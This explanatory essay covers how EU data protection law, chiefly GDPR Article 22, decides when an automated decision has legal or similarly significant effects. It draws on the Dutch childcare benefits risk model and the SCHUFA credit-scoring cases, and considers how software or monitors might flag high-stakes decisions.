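# How AI Systems Could Recognize Decisions with Legal or Serious Personal Effects

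## Which automated decisions the law treats as serious

Automated decision-making means using software to make a decision about a person without a human meaningfully weighing the outcome. A streaming service does this when it recommends a film, and a bank does it when its website refuses a loan within seconds. The software can work in much the same way in both cases. It gathers data about a person, compares them with data about other people and produces a score for how likely the viewer is to finish the film or the applicant is to repay the loan. A ranking or a cutoff then turns the score into an outcome. Data protection law calls the scoring step profiling, which means the automated analysis or prediction of personal aspects such as reliability or creditworthiness.

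The law treats an automated loan refusal differently from a poor film recommendation because of its effect on people. A viewer can pick another film, but a family refused a loan may lose the flat it had found. The applicant cannot overrule the software and often cannot find out what counted against them. A right to a human reviewer makes sense for loan refusals but would be absurd for film recommendations. Many laws therefore contain a significance test, a rule for deciding whether a decision's effect on a person is serious enough to trigger protection.

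A deployer, the organization that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people, may make millions of these decisions a year, and no lawyer applies that test to each one. Whether software could pick out the serious ones depends on which facts the test requires and who has them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a "right not to be subject" to decisions that software makes alone, including by profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affect them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, splits this rule into three conditions, all of which must hold.

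There must be a decision. Whether there is one can be unclear, because software often produces only a number that somebody else acts on. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to rule on when a credit score is already a decision.

The decision must also be solely automated, meaning that the deployer reached it without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer understands the output, has the authority to change it and actually considers the case. If an employee approves every score without reading it, Article 22 still applies.

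Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, duties or legal status, such as a refused benefit or a cancelled contract. A similarly significant effect is a practical one about as serious, such as losing access to work. The GDPR does not define this second kind further. Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, gives two examples: a request for credit made online that software turns down, and "e-recruiting practices" in which no human takes part. The credit example is an outcome, so a deployer that generalized from it would search its records for refusals. The recruiting example is a practice, whatever its result for a particular candidate, so a deployer that generalized from it would mark everything its hiring software does. The GDPR leaves open a wide range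 of cases between these examples and the film recommendation, and European regulators later wrote criteria for them.

Article 22(2) allows a serious, solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A deployer may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Other articles require the deployer to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

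Rijo traces legal limits on automated decisions to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assesses human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive generalized this into a right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the right as Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling.

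The phrase "right not to be subject" to something has long been ambiguous. It could mean that the person has to object, or that the deployer may not do it in the first place. EU data protection authorities chose the stricter reading in 2017 and treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition. If people had to object, their objections would help identify the serious decisions, since few would bother to object to a film recommendation. Under a prohibition, the deployer has to recognize that a decision is serious before making it, without an objection to alert it.

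### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. It would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and keep the safeguards in the other two. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Under that wording, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only on the same grounds as today, which are contract, law or explicit consent. But the contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

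*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes. EDRi reads the new opening as turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A ban with three exceptions and a permission with three conditions logically allow the same decisions, so the objection depends on how courts and companies would treat doubtful cases. Lawyers tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly.

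Under the current contract ground, an applicant can argue that a bank which employs loan officers does not *need* to decide by software alone. That argument would fail under the Commission's text. EDRi expects the change to make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports the change and calls it the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22.

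The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less keen than the Commission to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note to ambassadors dated 22 June, mentions five compromise texts since January. According to Barczentewicz, the draft of 21 May kept a broader rewrite of Article 22 but returned to the "right not to be subject" formula, and so to a prohibition in principle. The point about contracts survived only in a recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding in the way an article is. The draft also gave the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, the task of specifying criteria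 for profiling decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz considers this a fault because the regulators would continue to interpret the rule they enforce.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, five months after that draft and two weeks after ambassadors had examined an earlier compromise without adopting it (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament has no position yet, and talks between the institutions cannot start until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations inside the Parliament have paused after a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from the Swedish business association Svenskt Näringsliv. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of the year,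 but this one now looks unlikely to meet that deadline.

In December 2026, Article 22 still applies as the EU adopted it in 2016. The Commission's version would keep the significance test, so a deployer would still have to determine whether an effect is legal or similarly significant before it knew whether it needed one of the permitted grounds.

### Seriousness and the machine's share

Whether Article 22 covers a decision depends on how seriously it affects the person and how much of it the machine made. These two conditions can vary independently. A film recommendation and an instant loan refusal are both wholly automated, but only the refusal is serious. If a loan officer studies the score, telephones the applicant and then refuses, the refusal is just as serious, but a person made it. Recital 71 makes the two conditions easy to confuse because both of its examples combine a serious subject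 with the absence of a human.

The questions need different evidence. The seriousness of the effect depends on what the decision changes for this person, such as whether a rejected applicant has other lenders to turn to or a suspended driver has other income. To judge the machine's share in the decision, one has to know how long the deployer's reviewers spend on a case, how often they depart from the score, and what happens to those who do. A program that reads loan applications could make a reasonable estimate of the effect, but the applications contain no information about the reviewers.

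The two also differ in how easily a deployer can evade them. A deployer can hardly make a loan refusal less serious, but it can easily have an employee click "approve" on each output, so that the decision is formally no longer solely automated even though the outcome for the applicant is the same. Some laws therefore require only material influence, which means that the output plays a real part in a decision that a person may still make. This prevents some of the evasion, but it is harder to judge how much influence is enough, because nearly every modern office decision involves some software.

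### Who could notice the stakes

A stakes classifier is any procedure, from a paper form to a neural network, that labels a decision or interaction as high-stakes or not. It can be placed at several points, and the information available to it depends on its placement.

Before deployment, a person can record on a form whether a system's decisions are serious. They know, or can ask, what the system is for, who will act on its output and whether anyone will review it. But one answer covers every decision the system makes, so a single mistake misclassifies all of them. The person also usually works for the deployer, which would often prefer the answer "not serious".

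A monitor, meaning a separate program or a human reviewer, can read each interaction while the system runs, including details that nobody could have predicted when filling in a form. For example, a company might buy a general-purpose chatbot to tidy up its emails and describe it as an email tool on the form. Months later, a manager might paste in five employee files and ask which two people to let go. A monitor would have access to that request, though it could not tell whether the manager would follow the advice.

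The model can also detect the stakes of a request. It might mention them in its answer or behave more cautiously. Even if it does neither, its internal numerical states might still differ between serious and trivial requests, and researchers can look for that difference with an activation probe, a small classifier trained on those states. The model has the request and whatever the deployer has told it about its role. If the manager removes the names and asks the chatbot to rank five "profiles" by reliability, neither the monitor nor the model may have any evidence that jobs depend on the ranking.

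### How a stakes classifier goes wrong

Most automated classifiers produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a decision is flagged as serious. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer serious decisions (false negatives) but flags more minor ones (false positives). Article 22 does not specify a threshold, so the deployer must decide how many missed serious decisions are tolerable.

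How useful a classifier's flags are depends on the base rate, the share of decisions or interactions that are high-stakes. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000, or 1%, are serious. A classifier that catches 90% of the serious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others would find 900 and miss 100. It would also flag 4,950 harmless requests, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. In a bank's lending department, where perhaps 20,000 of 100,000 requests are serious, the same classifier would flag 18,000 of them along with 4,000 harmless ones, and about 82% of its flags would be correct. An accuracy figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another unless the base rates are similar.

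If the deployer of the assistant lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 98% of the serious requests, it also wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The classifier then misses only 20 serious requests instead of 100, but the reviewers receive 20,780 flags a month, of which fewer than one in twenty is correct. People who open that many harmless cases are likely to stop examining them carefully, and then the human involvement the flag was meant to secure is no longer meaningful.

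These calculations assume that someone knows which requests were serious. That is easy to tell when a benefit was refused, but lawyers can disagree about whether another decision has a "similarly significant" effect. A classifier trained on one lawyer's labels will then look inaccurate when tested against another's.

False negatives are also usually harder to notice than false positives, which staff have to deal with. The duty to tell people about automated decisions applies to decisions that fall under Article 22, so a deployer that wrongly classes a decision as minor will probably not send the notice that might have led the person to complain. If a deployer adjusts its threshold in response to complaints, it will hear mostly from its own reviewers, who will ask for fewer flags.

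## The European regulators' test, and Dutch tax and benefit checks

European regulators set out their criteria for Article 22 of the GDPR in guidelines numbered WP251rev.01. The data protection authorities of the member states adopted them in October 2017, before the GDPR applied, and revised them in February 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Dutch judges have used them to decide whether an effect was serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

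The regulators' examples of legal effects include cancelled contracts, refused benefits and refused entry to a country. They say other effects must be about as serious as legal ones, based on the word "similarly", which the 1995 directive did not contain. Yet in the same passage they ask only that an effect be great or important enough "to be worthy of attention", which sounds like a much lower standard.

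### Three criteria and a fashion advertisement

Under the guidelines, a decision meets the threshold if it has the potential to do one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- affect the person for a long time or permanently
- in the most extreme case, exclude people or discriminate against them

The first criterion is nearly circular, since it defines a significant effect as one that significantly affects somebody. Duration is easier to measure, at least afterwards. Discrimination rarely shows in a single decision, so somebody has to compare the treatment of many people to find it.

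The regulators' examples are more useful. They include decisions about credit, health services and university admission, and decisions that deny someone a job or put them at a serious disadvantage. Software could recognize most of these from their subject alone. For example, a program that scores loan applications deals with credit, whatever the details of the case.

Advertising is harder to judge, because an advertisement's subject is a poor guide to its effect. The regulators' harmless example is an advertisement for a mainstream online fashion shop, shown to women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35. Targeted advertising typically stays below the threshold. Whether it crosses it depends on how intrusive the profiling is (for instance, whether the advertiser tracks people across websites and devices), what those people expect and want, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the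 advertiser exploits what it knows about their weaknesses. The regulators give the example of a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes one and goes further into debt.

Zwenne (2022), in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*, a set of lecture slides from Leiden University, adds the example of an online casino that advertises to a gambling addict. He quotes a 2016 Amsterdam judgment about a man who staked more than €2.2 million with an online gambling company in about a year and a half, lost €184,671.50 of it and ended up in an addiction clinic.

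The same software can show the same advertisement to a gambling addict and to someone who never gambles. To rate the effect on the addict, the system would need evidence of the addiction. It has that evidence if the advertiser targeted people because of their addiction. But if the software has only learned which users click, it may reach addicts reliably without any record of their addiction.

Two further examples in the guidelines have the same difficulty. Personalized prices can have a significant effect if they are high enough to effectively bar someone from a product, which depends on what that person can afford. A credit card company might cut a customer's limit because other people who live in the same area and use the same shops repay badly. Nothing the customer did would explain the cut, so they have little reason to suspect the cause.

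### The kind of decision and its potential

In April 2024 the Dutch state secretary for tax asked the country's data protection authority whether the automated handling of tax returns needed a new law. The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, answered on 10 October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It explained how to work out whether a step in an automated process falls under Article 22, then went through the steps the tax office had described. It did not investigate what the office actually did.

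It reads two of the article's terms very broadly. Profiling occurs whenever software applies a general assumption to an individual to analyze or predict something about them. A tax office is profiling if it selects claims above a certain amount because people who claim that much often make mistakes. It is not profiling if it selects the same claims because a different tax rate applies above that amount, since it is only applying a rule to a known fact. When software marks 1% of applicants as risky, it also profiles the other 99% as low-risk.

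The term "decision" is equally broad and covers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The authority suggests that Dutch words for "act" or "choice" would fit better than the formal term in the Dutch text. Picking a file for a manual check therefore counts as a decision, even though the person concerned gets no letter about it and cannot appeal against it separately.

Because these terms are so broad, the seriousness of the effect has to be the main limit on what Article 22 covers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens admits that seriousness is hard to assess, because it depends on the case and EU lawmakers gave little guidance. It mainly considers what a type of decision could do to people, whatever happened in a particular case. It takes this approach from the Amsterdam appeal court's 2023 rulings on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber. If a type of decision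 can deprive people of income, Article 22 still protects a driver who happened to gain from it. Favourable decisions therefore count, as do consequences that may never occur.

A deployer could therefore classify each type of decision by its stakes once, in advance, without examining millions of individual cases. But the deployer would have to know everything that type of decision can lead to, including what other people do with the result.

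According to the authority, having to supply more information about an application is not normally a significant effect, even if it takes time and effort. An ordinary check that the applicant could foresee is not normally one either, provided that it does not automatically lead to something drastic, such as an unannounced home visit. A higher chance that the check will uncover mistakes does not normally count either, because anyone who applies for money can expect the authorities to correct errors.

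A higher chance of grave consequences, however, can be a significant effect in itself. The authority also expects an effect to be significant if being marked as a risk

- follows the person for a long time or into another context
- leads to repeated intrusive investigations
- reinforces itself, so that one selection makes the next more likely
- reaches other public bodies, which can attach consequences of their own.

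On the lasting effects of a risk label, the authority cites a Hague district court judgment of 5 February 2020 about SyRI, a government system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. In the passage that Zwenne quotes, the court left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. But it found that the report, and the person's entry in a register of such reports, significantly affected private life, and it weighed this in deciding that the SyRI legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights. On this reasoning, a flag can have a serious effect before any official acts on it.

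### Picking a tax return and assessing the tax

The tax office runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. A rule might select first-time homeowners, for example, because they often make mistakes. If no rule applies, software issues the assessment, the formal statement of what the person owes. Otherwise, the return may go to an official first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the selection of a return and the assessment that follows as separate steps, and examines the effects of each.

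Suppose a homeowner's tax return is not picked for a check. The assessment has a legal effect, because it creates a debt or a refund, and no human took part in it, so Article 22 applies. Dutch law lifts the article's prohibition for public bodies unless the decision is based on profiling. The assessment is based on the homeowner's own figures, not on the profile. The choice not to pick the return did rest on profiling, but it had no significant effect, because the tax office accepted those figures. The authority concludes that the tax office may automate the assessment, with the safeguards of general administrative law.

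This works well if the return is correct. But if a homeowner forgot a deduction, a check could have caught it, and the low-risk profile cost them money. The authority seems aware of this problem, since elsewhere in the advice it wants systems to look for signs that citizens have made mistakes to their own disadvantage.

Now suppose the software picks the return and an official reviews it. The assessment still has a legal effect, but it is no longer solely automated if the official's involvement is meaningful. For that, the authority requires the official to know how the selection rule works and to check whether its assumption is true of this homeowner. Otherwise the assessment still falls under Article 22.

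Being picked also delays the homeowner's assessment and leads to questions from officials, who may go through the whole return or, for a self-employed person, all the accounts. The authority doesn't consider these effects significant, even in combination. It would consider them significant if the same person faced a full review year after year, for instance because being picked once is a reason to be picked again. It would reach the same view if the rules gave a group a substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations over a long period, and the consequences were severe enough. The authority has no evidence that the tax office's rules do this. If they did, the office would have to change them or obtain a law that specifically allows the effect.

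A single run of the software doesn't contain the information needed for that last judgment. A rule that asks a homeowner two extra questions a year looks trivial in 2024 and again in 2025, and only the history shows that the same person has answered them five times.

### How the childcare benefit model picked families

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, and about 583,000 households received this benefit when the authority investigated it. The benefits agency, which was then part of the tax office, pays in advance and often checks later, which leaves it open to fraud. After criminals had collected benefits in the names of people they brought over from Bulgaria, the agency focused increasingly on stopping abuse. In 2019 it emerged that the agency had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros, a case known in the Netherlands as the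 childcare benefits scandal.

Software was only one of several causes of the scandal. From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency used a risk model for childcare and housing benefits. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the authority's investigation report of July 2020, describes how the model worked. The agency trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month the model used several dozen indicators to give each new application or change a score between 0 and 1. Officials then checked those with the highest scores.

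*Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, a list of the indicators by year, includes the distance between the home and the childcare centre, the number of times the applicant had moved, outstanding debts to the agency and the number of people registered at the address. None of these is a condition for receiving the benefit. The authority later described general assumptions of this kind as profiling.

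Staff capacity largely determined the cutoff, and nobody based it on how badly a check could hurt a family. One employee told the authority that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The agency had said that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and added the next highest scores.

The official who received a file could not see which indicators had raised its score. The agency withheld payment from new applicants until the official had finished reviewing the file. Families that already received the benefit kept getting the old amount while they waited for a decision on the change they had requested. In most of these cases, the official also asked for documents.

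### What happened to them

Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's own study of the consequences of manual handling, reports almost 93,000 applications that the model picked, about 26,000 for childcare and 67,000 for housing. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The agency responsible for compensation has recognized about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people involved as victims of the scandal.

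The sampled files suggest that missing or incomplete replies to letters, rather than real errors found by the model, may explain part of the 60 to 70%. Among 100 childcare cases in which officials had stopped the benefit, they had asked 92 families for information, and 88 of those families had not answered fully. The law required a reminder before the agency could stop payments, but officials sent one to only six of the 88. Some of these families may have had no right to the benefit, but others may have just missed a letter.

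The agency also attached the label "intent or gross negligence" in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases (about 12%) and 612 of the 66,828 housing cases (just under 1%). It could refuse people with this label a personal repayment plan. During some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label, whatever the person had intended.

Officials could also mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change straight to a manual check. The authority would warn about this kind of repetition in 2024. Officials added the mark in 233 of 600 sampled childcare files that the model had selected, compared with 186 of 600 files that the agency had selected because the benefit was high. Although officials made the decision to add the mark, they were reviewing those 233 files because the model had selected them.

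Otherwise, Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that officials handled the model's files more harshly than those from other checks. In the childcare sample, excluding a group chosen because they were recognized victims, 146 of 500 people picked by the model later turned out to be victims, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group. The agency did not draw this sample to represent all applicants, so these shares are not rates for applicants in general. But they suggest that selection by the model was no more dangerous than being sent to the same officials another way.

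The comparison has an important limit for Article 22 because both groups had been checked. The study measured whether one way of being selected for a check was worse than another, while the significance test concerns how being selected at all affected people. To measure that, the agency would have had to compare selected families with similar families whose applications went through without a check.

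### Why Article 22 did not catch the model

In its 2020 report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the agency had used nationality unlawfully. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. The authority held this use unnecessary and discriminatory, because many foreigners are entitled to the benefit and an indicator for lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive. It also objected that the agency stored Dutch citizens' second nationalities and searched by nationality in fraud investigations. One such search covered 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. In 2021 the authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million, as Computable reported.

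The authority dealt with Article 22 in a few lines. It found no solely automated decision, because officials reviewed every application that the model picked. It therefore did not go on to consider whether being picked had a serious effect on the applicant.

This is an understandable false negative. The tax office described the model as a way to choose which applications staff should spend time on. On that description, the selection is internal planning, and a person later makes the decision about the family's money. Someone filling in a form that asked "Does this system decide on benefits?" could honestly have answered no.

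Stopping a benefit is a legal effect under the 2018 criteria, and the regulators give it as an example. But officials stopped the benefits, so whether the criteria cover the case depends on whether their involvement was meaningful. By the standard of the 2024 advice, it probably was not, because an official who cannot see why the model picked a family cannot check whether the assumption behind the choice is true of that family. The agency could reply that its officials tested each application against the legal requirements and did not need to know where the score came from. That would be a fair point if the review were neutral, but it is weaker when the official knows the file is under review because a computer flagged it as suspicious.

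The delay in payment leads to the opposite problem. Under the 2024 advice, a human has to come between the automated decision and its effect on the person. For new applicants, the delay began before an official had dealt with the file, so it counts as automated. The authority regards a late tax assessment as insignificant, but a late childcare payment can be significant for parents who need the money for this month's bill and cannot go to work without childcare. According to an April 2022 analysis summarized by Dienst Toeslagen, many of the people picked were single and had low incomes.

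The strongest ground for flagging the model is the higher chance of grave consequences, which the authority counts as an effect of the selection itself. Families who were picked faced officials who cut or stopped most of the benefits they examined, and risked a label that could block a repayment plan. But the agency could have used the same advice to argue the opposite, because the advice doesn't count a higher chance of mistakes coming to light as significant. Whether a cut is a grave consequence or a corrected mistake depends on whether it was right. The agency believed its cuts were right, because until the end of 2019 it applied the rules very strictly and thought the law required the results.

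So a classifier that relied on the agency's own view of its outcomes would probably have labelled the selection as minor. The families' objections could have provided a warning. Families filed only about 3,700 objections over nearly 93,000 applications, but in the childcare sample the agency accepted 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision. Such a high error rate among the people who complained was a reason to check the cases of the many who had not.

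The 2024 advice would have made it much easier to flag the model, but it came almost five years after the agency last used the model. Article 22 applied only during the model's final 18 months of use. In July 2020 the agency abandoned the model for good because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements.

### Which facts a system could have

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, already expects software to recognize some high-stakes decisions. Under Dutch administrative law, an agency may set a payment without first hearing the person only if it can later undo all the harm from a mistake. The authority concludes that an automated system must itself detect cases where that might be impossible. Taking the person's income and assets into account, the system should hold back a surprising or relatively large bill that is due soon if it could force the person into a step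 they can't reverse. The person must then have a chance to respond before the agency decides.

A tax office could build much of this. It knows the amount, the due date and usually the income, so it could stop a bill that exceeds, say, two months' income. It would not know that a parent has already borrowed from relatives or is about to lose a flat. The authority's wider test for selection steps requires more facts, some of which a system could get more easily than others.

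| Fact the test needs | Could the system read it from its own records? |
|---|---|
| What happens automatically when it picks a file, such as a hold on payment | Yes, if the same system controls the payment |
| How often it has picked this person before | Yes, if it keeps the history |
| How often picked files end in a cut, a fine or a damaging label | Only if someone links it to case files and debt records |
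| Whether some groups face more checks over the years | Partly, because it may lack data on the groups |
| Whether the person can cope with a delay or a large bill | Partly, from income, but rarely from savings or family circumstances |
| Whether the reviewer understands why it picked the file | No, although it can record whether it displayed the reasons |
| What other bodies do with its scores | No, although it can record that it sent them |
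| Whether the resulting cuts were correct and proportionate | No |

Linking the records is difficult. When Dienst Toeslagen examined its 2,400 sample files, it could not include the "intent or gross negligence" labels, one of the gravest consequences of being picked, because the system that held the benefit files did not show them.

A deployer's account of its own system can also be wrong. In July 2017 the tax office told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. But the model's own scorecards listed nationality as an indicator until October 2018, and the tax office's director did not correct the statement until April 2019. A stakes classifier that relied on the tax office's description during those 21 months would have used false information.

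## SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself the decision

The Dutch benefits agency both scored applications and decided on them, but in consumer credit two companies usually split this work. A credit agency uses data about people's bills and debts to score them, and a bank buys the score and decides whether to lend. If the applicant complains, the bank can blame the score, and the agency can reply that the bank was free to ignore it. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the credit agency.

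### A refused loan and a trade secret

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks, shops and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did in the past.

A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which data went into the score or how they were weighted, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

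In October 2018 OQ complained to the Hesse data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges suspected that the score normally determined whether a lender would deal with someone, and asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan. Companies had generally assumed that a human at this last step kept them outside Article 22.

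### How the Court reached the score

The CJEU gave its judgment on 7 December 2023 and took the three conditions of Article 22 in order.

The Court first considered the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. It concluded that the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating how likely someone is to pay. It based this on the wording of Article 22 and on recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure".

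The court addressed the second condition, sole automation, in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described it as automated in its question. The bank employee's involvement made no difference here because the decision under examination was now SCHUFA's, made before the employee saw the file.

For the third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' findings about lenders. Banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The bank therefore drew "strongly" on the score, and the score significantly affected the applicant.

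The Court found that the purpose of Article 22 supported this reading. If scoring were only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She could ask the bank, but even if Article 22 applied to its refusal, the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent the article.

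This is a good argument for making SCHUFA explain its scores, since nobody else can. It is a weaker argument for the right to human intervention, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan.

How far bank staff defer to a score would normally help to show how much of the bank's decision was automated. The CJEU instead used it to show how seriously SCHUFA's own decision, the score itself, affected the applicant. On this approach, a score can have a significant effect only if somebody acts on it, so how serious that effect is depends on how another company uses the score.

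### What the Court left open

Since Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, SCHUFA needed one of the permitted grounds for its scoring. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was such a ground. The judges had serious doubts, partly because section 31 regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. If the section was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA had been breaking the prohibition.

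German lawmakers have since replaced the section with a new section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Six days later, the country's data protection authorities set out their reading of it in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They regard section 37a only as a further exception to the prohibition in Article 22, so an agency still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data.

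The CJEU did not specify how much reliance is enough. It wrote that the bank "draws strongly" on the score and that the score "plays a determining role", which need not mean the same thing. A score that counts for half of a bank's own rating might satisfy the first phrase but not the second. In this dispute, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", but the Court did not make that a minimum.

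A comment on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) described this part of the reasoning as less clear than the rest, and noted that the score counts as a decision only because of a factual finding about the bank. This matters in practice because SCHUFA performs the same calculation for every lender, yet it could be making a prohibited decision for one and only supplying information to another, without knowing which.

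The Court can be defended for not putting a number on "draws strongly", because it answers questions about EU law and leaves the facts to national judges, and the phrase was already in the question from Wiesbaden. A bank could also have easily exploited a fixed percentage by approving just enough people with low scores to stay below it. But a credit agency that wants to obey the law still has to decide which of its scores are covered.

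### Refusals over a phone, electricity and solar panels

The next major case, C-203/22, concerned a much smaller contract, for mobile phone service at €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the comment *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, so a program that searched the agency's records for bad scores could have missed this refusal.

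The CJEU did not have to decide whether losing a €10 contract is a significant effect, because an Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision. The remaining question was what that information had to contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment of 27 February, explains that the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Merely handing over the algorithm is not enough. The rules on automated decisions have therefore been applied to a €10 contract, but the case is weak support for the view that every refusal of this size is significant.

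In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled on a case involving the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. According to noyb, the Vienna privacy organization that represented the complainant, KSV1870 rated the complainant automatically without asking them first, the supplier then automatically refused them a contract, and they learned nothing about either step. The authority found the scoring unlawful and prohibited it. noyb describes the consequences as far-reaching and treats the case as an application of the SCHUFA judgment, which would mean that refusing an energy contract was significant enough for the judgment to apply. This is the winning side's account, but the result is plausible because a household needs electricity more than it needs one particular phone contract.

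On 28 May 2026, Berlin's administrative court upheld a data protection warning against a solar installer that ran SCHUFA checks on potential customers before first visiting their homes. A homeowner with a bad result could presumably lose the appointment. The court held that the check had no lawful basis. PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over SCHUFA checks run before site visits* attributes the outcome mainly to a privacy notice that the firm had not updated after it changed when it ran the check. A company needs a lawful basis for any use of personal data, however minor the consequences, so the ruling does not establish that a lost appointment is a significant effect.

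In June 2025, the regional appeal court in Nuremberg proposed a stricter test (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It considered whether the refusal concerned an area of life that matters to the person, and whether the service was unavailable elsewhere even on clearly worse terms. Under that test, the Austrian phone customer might have lost if another operator had been willing to accept her at twice the price.

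An agency's software could not easily apply the Nuremberg test, because it has no list of the other offers open to a customer. Those offers also may not be independent, since the next operator may buy its scores from the same agency. One wrong entry could then lead several operators to refuse the customer, even though each refusal looks minor if the customer is assumed to have other offers.

### The German courts and the missing evidence

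After the CJEU's judgment, many Germans sued SCHUFA for explanations, and most courts gave them little help. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) describes a "clash of courts" over where profiling ends and automated decision-making begins. The appeal court in Stuttgart held that generating a credit score was profiling but not an automated decision. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), an order from another appeal court, held that creating or transmitting a score was not enough, because an automated decision must have a direct legal effect without any independent action by a third party. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, which treated calculating a score as a decision precisely when a third party acted on it.

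In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) accused the German civil courts of largely keeping their old position with new arguments, and of failing in their duty to make EU law effective.

Even a court that accepted the CJEU's reading needed proof that a lender had relied on the score, and the judges in Nuremberg placed the burden of proof on the consumer. They did not require SCHUFA to explain how its customers used the score, because SCHUFA knew no more than the consumer about how they made decisions. That was a fair account of SCHUFA's knowledge, but it meant that the consumer lost whenever the bank did not disclose whether it had relied on the score.

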